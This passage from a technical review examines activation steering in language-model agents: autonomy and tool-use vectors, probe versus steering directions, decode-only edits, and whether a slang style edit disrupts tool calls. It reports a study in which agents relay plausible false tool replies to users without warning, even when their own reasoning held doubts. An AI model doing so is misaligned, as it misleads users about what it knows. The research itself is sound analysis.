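At α = 1, the autonomy vector may have made the model ask the user more often, although the rise could be chance (p = 0.21). At α = 5, the agent stopped calling tools. The tool-call count doesn't show whether it wrote gibberish, wrote broken tool calls or answered in prose. Requests to the user are a poor measure of autonomy on their own, since this broken agent made none.

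The tool-use vector had a less regular effect. The share of scenarios with at least one tool call fell from 48% at α = 1 to 42% at α = 2, then rose to 74% at α = 3. The drop is only three scenarios and may be noise, but the rise is 16 scenarios, which is hard to attribute to chance. Yap compares the rise to a phase transition.

The average of 4.00 other calls at α = 3 is misleading, though. Its effect size is only 0.39, lower than the 0.63 for the much smaller average at α = 2. If the average of 4.00 and its effect size are both right, the number of calls per scenario had a standard deviation of about 13. Counts can't go below zero, so a few runs probably made dozens of calls each while most made hardly any. Web searches were 88% of all calls in this condition, and Yap calls the searching compulsive. Getting stuck in a loop of searches would be a failure for a coding agent, but it raises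 the average for tool use here.

Yap concludes that each trait has its own usable range of steering strengths. Autonomy works at α = 2 and 3, deference only around α = 2, and tool use changes sharply at α = 3. Yap tested only whole-number strengths, with 50 scenarios each, so the edges of these ranges are approximate. But a single strength for all the vectors would have failed, since α = 3 gave the most tool calls with one vector and none with another.

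### Five traits, one tendency

Yap then checked how each vector, at α = 2, affected measures of all five traits. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. The autonomy vector moved the tool-use measure by 1.00 and its own by 0.94. The persistence and risk vectors each moved the autonomy measure by 1.29, but the persistence vector lowered its own measure by only 0.52, and the risk vector moved its own by only 0.40. Adding the deference vector made the model defer less. Yap interprets these results to mean that all five vectors mainly affect whether the model acts instead of asking the user, and have a secondary effect on which action it takes. For example, the autonomy vector led to a mixture of searching and running code, while the tool-use vector led mostly to searching.

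The evidence for a single tendency is weaker than the five vectors and five measures suggest, because the autonomy and deference measures are the same number with opposite signs. Yap calculated both from requests to the user, so an agent that stops asking counts as more autonomous and less deferential, whatever it does instead. This matters most for the risk vector. It didn't raise the number of other calls at any strength, so its large effect on autonomy must come from fewer questions alone.

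The evidence is stronger for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which reduced questions and also increased other calls. Yap acknowledges that the measures overlap and suggests having a language model rate the runs on more detailed behaviours. Ong and colleagues used such ratings with other models and also found that one scale accounted for much of the variation in side effects.

The vectors are almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine similarity of 0.086, so the shared tendency doesn't come from a shared direction in activation space. Several different edits apparently lead later layers to the same behaviour. But asking the user was also the agent's most common action, which almost any large disturbance might make rarer. Comparing these vectors with random directions would help to separate the two explanations.

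An experimenter can't rule out a change in tool use from a vector's name or its angle to other vectors. A slang vector, for example, could be perpendicular to all five of these and still make an agent ask fewer questions.

### Two accurate probes, only one useful vector

The risk and tool-use vectors came from the same SAE at layer 21 and had similar norms, 22.45 and 23.84. Their probes also performed about equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance in their labels on held-out examples. But the tool-use vector made the agent use its other tools more, while the risk vector only suppressed behaviour. Overlap between the vectors can't explain this difference, since each accounts for about 0.4% of the other's squared length in the residual stream.

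Probe accuracy therefore didn't predict which vector would steer the agent as intended. The risk vector had a large but unintended causal effect, cutting questions to the user more than the autonomy vector did at the same strength. Yap thus overstates the result by calling the risk direction causally inert, meaning that it accompanies cautious or bold behaviour without helping to produce it. The model's representation of risk may also still affect its decisions, because the probe may have found the wrong direction for steering.

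Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show how this can happen. They built a family of directions between a classifier and a simple difference of averages:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and Σ_W describes how activations vary within each group. w_λ points along Δμ when λ is very large, but when λ is small it gives less weight to whatever varies a lot within the groups, which makes w_λ a better classifier.

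Suppose a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and doesn't change the second, while both coordinates contain the same random noise. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe points roughly along (1, −1), even though the concept lies along (1, 0). Steering along the probe would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, always comparing directions that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the difference of averages as the best probes did. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or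 disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker found and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

Two other papers also find that a direction can predict a model's behavior without steering it well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, such as whether to use JSON or plain text. The direction that best separated the two sides scored only 0.156 for steering, but an average of four separate probes reached 0.530, so a direction built from probes can work. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), steering with a probe's weights or a difference of averages didn't consistently make answers more accurate, and five more elaborate methods also failed. Those tests were small, but they suggest that some predictable outcomes don't have a simple direction that controls them.

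Yap didn't test steering the traits with the plain difference between the two groups' average activations, which is the obvious next step. Yap says that if this simpler vector worked as well, the SAE would be useful only for choosing and interpreting features. The simpler method is a serious alternative. It beat the linear probe in AxBench, and in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), simple differences changed which tool a model called in 56% to 78% of tool pairs.

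### Steering only what the model writes

Yap also varied which tokens the autonomy vector affected and found that steering only during decoding made no significant difference. The unsteered averages were again 1.04 requests and 0.30 other calls.

| Tokens steered | α | Requests to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 38% |
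| Decode only | 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 38% |
| Prefill only | 2 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 42% |
| All | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Prefill only | 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 72% |
| All | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |

Yap infers that the model decides whether to ask or act while it processes the prompt, and that the DeltaNet layers carry this decision forward in their memory. Other work independently supports an early decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with scores above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. These predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may still change some decisions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) similarly predicts from the last prompt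 token whether a task needs a tool.

The role of DeltaNet is much less certain. The two models that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied use ordinary attention, so an early decision doesn't require DeltaNet. Herbster and colleagues also found that steering only the generated tokens was much weaker in Llama 3.3 70B, another attention model. Yap applied the autonomy vector at layer 22, which is followed by 12 DeltaNet layers and five attention layers, and either kind could have carried the effect of the edited prompt.

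Yap also overstates the decode result by describing it as zero effect. At α = 2, requests to the user fell by 0.30 per scenario, about a third of the fall when Yap steered every token. With 50 scenarios, that could be chance or a moderate real effect. The evidence for no effect is stronger for other calls, which rose by only 0.02, compared with 1.80 when every token was steered.

The larger problem is that Yap tried decode-only steering with only one vector, at the two lowest strengths. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured how strong an edit had to be before most answers became corrupted. The limit was a factor of 3 in both a Gemma and a Llama model when every token was steered, but 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama when only the output tokens were. Those answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the limits would probably be closer together in a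 long agent run, where the model writes much more. Even so, a strength of 2 may have been far too weak for a fair test of decode-only steering.

Steering during decode seems to matter when the prompt is also steered. At α = 3, extending the edit from the prompt to every token tripled the other tool calls, from 0.64 to 1.92, and halved the share of scenarios without any call. If the model had fixed its behaviour during prefill, the extra steering should have changed little. The deference vector, however, worked about as well when applied to the prompt alone.

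The null result may be partly due to where decoding begins. The model generates its first new token from the last prompt position, which is processed during prefill. If that token opens a tool call, decode-only steering starts too late to prevent the call, though it could still affect which tool the model names.

### Why slang could still take hold in Kimi

The difference between style and decisions may explain why the null result differs from the Kimi demonstration on Latent Space, where slang appeared after Bissell switched the feature on in the middle of a task. Slang can appear in almost any sentence, so an edit during decode has hundreds of chances to change a word, and each slang word joins the context and makes further slang more likely. The decision to ask the user or run code depends on a few tokens, such as the name of the tool. A weak edit could therefore visibly change the style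 but leave most decisions unchanged.

The Kimi edit may also have applied during prefill, because text returned by a tool enters the model's context through a new prefill. If the slang feature was on for all tokens, the edit also applied to the tokens of each file the agent read after Bissell switched it on. That would make the demonstration closer to Yap's steering of every token than to steering only during decode. Goodfire says it can turn features up or down while the model writes its chain of thought, which would be steering during decode, but it doesn't say which tokens the edit covers.

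Serving software can also affect the comparison. Some agent software reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. With decode-only steering, this would remove the edit from the stored results for the model's earlier messages, as an older version of vLLM did. If the edit is also active in prefill, reprocessing would apply it to the entire history, including text from before the experimenter switched the feature on.

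If decode-only steering changes style more easily than decisions, it could be a safer way to add slang to a coding agent. Yap tested one vector built for autonomy and no style edit, so the study can't show whether it does. An experimenter could find a slang direction in the same Qwen model, steer with it and with the autonomy vector during decode only, and raise both strengths until the text breaks down. The goal would be to find a range of strengths at which the slang is obvious and the agent chooses the same tools as an unsteered agent.

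## How tool calls are represented, and whether a style edit disturbs them

To make a tool call, a model has to decide that a tool is needed, choose one from a list, fill in the arguments, and get the syntax right. A slang edit could disrupt any of these steps without affecting the others. Several 2026 studies steer parts of this process separately, in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

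Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* that a single direction can control how often a model calls tools. They gave Qwen3-4B a web search tool, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a system prompt that allowed tool use but didn't require it. For a few thousand questions, they recorded the log-probability that the model would start its answer with the marker that opens a tool call. They averaged the activations separately for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple α of it to every token's activation at layer 22.

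The share of questions with a tool call rose from 7% to 82% at α = 2 and fell to zero at α = −2. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering with live search raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.56, with about 1.1 searches per question. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the test drew its questions from the tenth of PopQA with the most obscure subjects. Accuracy also rose in the four other models tested, the largest of which has 30 billion parameters.

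The direction also suppressed calls to six tools, including translation and SQL queries, that were not on the list when the researchers built the direction. For five of the six, it worked better than an equally long direction built for that tool alone. The decision to call a tool therefore seems partly separate from the choice of tool. At α = 2, the model still used search for all its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic, and Python for 90% of its calls on coding tasks. But the unsteered model made calls only on the arithmetic questions, so the search and Python figures have no baseline.

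When Chen and colleagues removed this direction by setting the component along it to zero, the call rate of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, rose from 37% to 90%. The model's activations normally have a negative component along the direction, so setting it to zero pushed the model towards calling tools. Removing a style direction built from contrasting texts could change the style, or other behaviour, in the same way.

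At layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, α = −2 lowered the log-probability of a tool call by 11.6, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9. This resembles the reversal that Goodfire saw in DeepSeek-R1, where a stronger edit brought back the original behaviour. The Qwen3-4B measurement covers only the first generated token, before the model has any output of its own to correct, so at least some reversals must come from how later layers respond to a large edit.

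Many models call tools too readily. On When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where a call would be wrong, six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters made the right decision only 55% to 70% of the time. In one case, a model called a Spotify tool instead of asking for the missing song name and device. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, trained an SAE for each model. They picked out one group of features that were more active before tool calls and another that were more active before requests for information. If m is the first group's average activation minus the second's, their model of the decision is:

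P(call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βm + β₀)))

The fitted β₀ was positive in all six models, so each was more likely than not to call a tool when the two groups were equally active (m = 0). With made-up values of β = 2 and β₀ = 1, the probability of a call would be 73% at m = 0 and would fall to 50% at m = −0.5.

Shi and colleagues describe this offset as an intrinsic bias towards calling. This may be an overstatement, because equal average activations in two groups of features don't necessarily represent equal evidence, and a different choice of features could move the neutral point. The steering result doesn't depend on this interpretation. They shifted m by −β₀/β to cancel the offset, which raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models. Overall accuracy rose by up to 5 points, with little loss on requests that did need a call.

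### Suppressing calls can cost more than the calls

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), the group that steered Qwen3-4B, also tested what models lose when an edit suppresses their tool calls. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, they had five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters write a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", before each step. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation at tool headings from the average at reasoning headings. Adding this vector at a heading made tool calls rarer, and removing the activation's component along it made them more common.

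In maths, suppression cut the number of calls by more than three quarters in every model. Many of the calls were evidently unnecessary, because accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 4.3 points in four of the models, though it fell by 10.6 in the fifth, Mistral-Small.

The loss was larger on questions that need current information:

| Model | Unsteered: calls, accuracy | Calls suppressed: calls, accuracy | Calls encouraged: calls, accuracy |
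|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.67, 49% | 1.12, 39% | 2.92, 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.05, 56% | 1.50, 45% | 3.87, 44% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 1.19, 59% | 1.20, 47% | 1.87, 45% |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.73, 62% | 1.48, 49% | 3.20, 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.08, 63% | 1.90, 49% | 2.99, 48% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss under suppression to missing searches. But accuracy fell by 9 to 15 points whether the edit made tool calls rarer or more common, and Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points with almost the same number of calls.

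The same thing happened when the model had to ask users for missing details. Llama 3.1 8B's score for recovering those details, on the first of two measures, fell from 54.8 to 16.3 when suppression cut its calls from 3.77 to 1.32. The score also fell, to 15.5, when the opposite edit raised its calls to 4.20.

The edits may have damaged something besides the decision to call, such as the content of the questions or how the model used the answers. The prompt may also be responsible, because the unsteered models apparently used the benchmark's original tool prompt, whereas steering required a prompt with headings. Running the heading prompt without steering would show how much of the loss comes from the edit. In either case, counting tool calls alone would have missed most of the damage, and it could also miss most of the damage from a slang edit.

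### Choosing the tool

When a model is about to name a tool, researchers can often change which one it names. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* averages the activations from two or three example requests per tool, taken just before the model would write the tool's name. To switch the model from one tool to another, it subtracts the first tool's average from the second's and adds 0.7 times the result to the activations for a new request, on a single token at the last layer.

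On a list of 15 tools, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs, across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models named the chosen tool in at most 1% of pairs. Many of the failures occurred because an edit to that one token at the last layer can change only the first token of the tool's name, and four of the names began with "get". Steering a weather request towards `get_news` therefore produced `get_weather`. Giving every tool a different first token raised the number of successful switches from 119 to 187 in Gemma 3 4B and from 150 to 188 in Qwen3-4B.

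Steering was much less precise on real software. ToolBench has groups of similar tools, such as three for finance whose names begin the same way. Steering usually moved the call to the right group but reached the right tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It failed every time between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`.

In a control, random vectors as long as the steering vectors switched the tool choice in at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer tested, which is the most reassuring result for a slang edit. It suggests that a model can still pick the same tool after a fairly large change to its activations, as long as the change is unrelated to tools. But a slang direction is not random, and Ong and colleagues found that real steering directions had far larger side effects than random ones. The control also edited one token, once, whereas a slang edit may affect every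 token in a long run.

A lack of visible errors at one strength is weak evidence that the next strength will cause none. As the researchers increased the strength, activations moved smoothly from one tool towards the other, but the call changed abruptly. In Gemma 3 4B, none of 20 pairs switched at strength 0.5, and 19 switched at 0.7. If a slang edit also pushed the model towards the wrong tool, it might cause no errors until a small increase in strength caused many.

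Counting tool-specific SAE features doesn't show how easy a model's tool choice is to steer. The researchers counted the features that were active for exactly one of the 15 tools. At layer 17, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B had 50 and the base version had 49, but steering switched 118 pairs in the tuned version and only 57 in the base version. In the smallest Gemma model, the base version had more of these features than the tuned one at some layers, and steering worked in neither. So even if an SAE has many features labelled "search" or "file reading", an experimenter may not be able to control those tools, and a style edit may still affect them.

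### Arguments and syntax

When steering changes which tool the model names, the model often writes arguments to suit the new tool. When researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from the weather tool to the search tool on "What is the weather in Tokyo?", it wrote the query "weather in Tokyo". Just putting the new name in the prompt had much the same effect, so the form of the arguments seems to depend on the name itself.

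A correctly formed tool call can still be useless. Switching the tool for the request "Set alarm for 7am" to one for directions produced a route from the current location to the nearest hospital. If a slang edit changed a tool name, the rest of the call could still be valid, and a syntax check would miss the error.

Arguments were much harder to steer directly. In 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B, the researchers tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the tool the same, and the argument never changed. They also failed in all ten attempts to switch the model between JSON and plain text. These results suggest that arguments and syntax are not easily changed by a brief edit, but the researchers edited only the token before the tool's name. A slang edit on all generated tokens would also affect the tokens of the argument itself, and they did not test an edit there.

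Familiar words also help a model write arguments that fit the tool's description. With the tool's name already in the prompt, 70% of Gemma's calls had arguments that fitted. When the researchers renamed the arguments `p1`, `p2` and so on, only 10% did. Tests of slang on an agent with unusual tools will therefore probably give different results from tests on an agent whose tools use familiar names such as `read_file` and `path`.

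Steering does break the syntax of tool calls when it is strong enough and applied to every token. In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B's calls as well-formed up to a strength of about 2, with malformed calls appearing at 3 in one of the three tool settings. At high strengths, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also called tools that didn't exist.

The format matters as well. In the heading study, a vector built from headings still removed 64% of Llama 3.1 8B's calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, and maths accuracy barely changed. A vector built from JSON actions for the same purpose also reduced calls in JSON, but produced so many malformed outputs that accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues ran these checks on one model and one kind of task, and call them preliminary.

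Unsteered models make format errors too. On 500 examples from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the number of outputs with no readable tool name ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 12B to 45 for Qwen3-4B.

### Using the tool's reply

Even after making a correct tool call, a model must judge whether the reply is reliable. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by replacing correct tool replies with plausible false ones. On average, the false content appeared in the final answer 68.0% of the time for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another language model and 35.5% for a code executor. Even on search questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false reply 56.4% of the time.

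Sometimes a model's reasoning contained the right answer, or at least doubts about a reply, but the model still gave the user the false answer without a warning.

Yang and colleagues also tried steering as a remedy. It reduced reliance on false replies and improved accuracy in some models, but a poorly chosen steering strength lowered performance. Prompting the model to verify replies gave the best overall balance.

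For a coding agent, a false tool reply might be an outdated file or a test result from the wrong branch. A slang edit could make the agent more or less willing to question such a reply without changing its calls. An experimenter could check this by giving the steered and unsteered agents the same mix of true and false replies. Counting calls would not be enough, because the agents often made more calls when the replies were false.

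### Perpendicular directions can still interact

A slang edit might leave tool calls intact if the directions for slang and tool use are nearly perpendicular. These studies compare tool directions with one another and with the model's output weights, but don't report the angle between a tool direction and a direction for slang, tone or length.

If the slang and tool-use directions were unrelated, the angle between them would probably be close to 90 degrees. In a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so an edit of norm 8 along one would move the stream by about 0.08 along the other. But slang and tool use may be related, because people who write in slang are usually chatting, and a model may have learned that chats rarely lead to tool calls. If the cosine were −0.1, the same edit would move the stream by 0.8 away from tool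 use.

Even exactly perpendicular directions would be independent only at the layer of the edit. Each later block first rescales the stream to a standard length. If a stream of norm 40 receives a perpendicular edit of norm 24, its norm rises to 46.6, and rescaling leaves everything else in it, including the signal for the right tool, 14% smaller than it would be without the edit.

Neurons can also combine the two directions. Suppose a neuron in a later layer adds the stream's components along the slang and tool directions and activates when the total exceeds 10. With a tool component of 4 and no slang, it stays inactive. Adding 8 along the slang direction raises the total to 12 and activates the neuron. Its output then goes back into the stream, where it can affect the choice of tool.

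A style vector that is nearly perpendicular to the activations representing tool calls can still disturb those calls. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector that suppresses tool calls was nearly perpendicular to the activations at tool headings, yet adding it cut maths calls from 3.53 to 0.82 per question. Yap's five vectors for Qwen3.5 were also almost perpendicular to one another, yet they affected much the same behaviour.

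The layer of a style edit matters because the tool choice becomes steerable fairly late in the network. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction between two tools switched the tool choice in 8 of 210 pairs at layer 21 of 36, and in 125 at layer 24. In a closely related version of the model, the direction for calling any tool also worked best between layers 21 and 24. A style edit in the middle of the network comes before this point, so the model computes its tool choice from activations that already contain the edit.

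Steering at later layers might avoid some of this mixing, because directions near the end of the network are more closely related to particular words. In the three models that *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* examines most closely, the average cosine between the tool direction and the difference in the two names' output weights rose from 0.03 or less about 30% of the way through the network to between 0.13 and 0.25 at the last layer. A late slang edit could mainly raise the scores of slang words, which don't compete strongly with a brace or a tool name. But when Chen and colleagues steered the call rate in Qwen3-4B, the last layers gave the most erratic results.

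### How slang could show while most calls survive

A small edit can change the wording of nearly every sentence and still leave most tool calls correct, because the model predicts syntax with much higher probability than wording. To use invented numbers, suppose a brace in a tool call leads the alternatives by 8 in log odds, and standard English leads slang by 0.5 where the model could use either. A slang edit that lowers both leads by 2 leaves the brace ahead by 6 but puts slang ahead by 1.5.

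| Choice | Lead before | Probability before | Lead after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct syntax token | 8 | 99.97% | 6 | 99.75% |
| Standard wording | 0.5 | 62% | −1.5 | 18% |

Even with slang that a reader would notice at once, the model would almost always get a single brace right. But over 200 syntax tokens, which an agent could write in ten calls, the edit lowers the chance of making no error from about 94% to 61%.

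These figures assume that the software samples each token according to its probability. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the syntax would not change because the correct token still ranks first, but the wording would switch to slang every time.

Many servers use a temperature between these extremes and divide every lead by it before sampling. At a temperature of 0.6, the slang edit raises the chance of at least one syntax error in 200 tokens only from 0.03% to 0.9%, and it lowers the probability of standard wording from 70% to 8%. A lower temperature would make the slang more consistent and syntax errors in tool calls less likely. A test of a slang edit should use the temperature the real agent uses, since a greedy test could miss nearly all the syntax errors.

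In a real model, the edit would not lower every token's lead by the same amount. A slang direction might barely affect a brace, because no slang word would fit there. Within a call, slang is most likely to appear in an argument written in ordinary language, such as a search query or a commit message. The slang in a query like "parser bug no cap" leaves the JSON valid but makes the search worse. A file path with one wrong token is also valid JSON, but it may point to another file.

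Some serving software can block any token that would break the JSON. This would prevent malformed calls, but it wouldn't correct a bad query, a wrong path or a poor choice of tool.

### Measuring the effect on tool calls

A direct test would edit the model's features for slang, persona or length, then score the agent's tool calls and completed tasks. The studies here all steer tool use itself, so they don't directly test whether a style edit disturbs it. The Kimi demonstration on Latent Space included no count of tool calls or completed tasks.

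Even for edits aimed at tools, there is little evidence from full agent tasks. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a test on 20 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The test replaced the model's choice of tool whenever the model's activations were closer to those for another tool. Across five models, task success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The method added no vector to the activations, and the paper describes steering inside an agent's loop as untested.

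The methods in these studies suggest two quick checks to run before a full set of agent tasks. The first is to add the slang edit and record the change in the log-probability of the marker that opens a tool call. This takes one forward pass per prompt and no generated text, so an experimenter could test thousands of prompts. It also includes the effect of later layers on the edit, which the angle between two directions does not. It would work less well on a reasoning model such as Kimi K2 Thinking, because Chen and colleagues had to skip the reasoning to read the decision from the first token.

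The second check feeds correct calls from unsteered runs back through the model with the edit on and records how far each correct token still leads the alternatives. This would replace the invented figures of 8 and 2 with measurements for braces, tool names, paths and queries. It would also detect a lead that had fallen from 8 to 1, which a greedy run would miss. The full runs would still be necessary because this check can't show how errors build up once the agent reads its own steered text.

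Both checks should include requests where the choice of tool is close, since a small shift is most likely to change those. The tool averages can help find these requests. On BFCL, unsteered models made more errors when a request's activation was about equally similar to the averages for two tools. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong call and one right call, the wrong call had the smaller gap between these two similarities 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. A test with only easy requests, such as opening a file the user has named, could make a harmful slang edit look safe.
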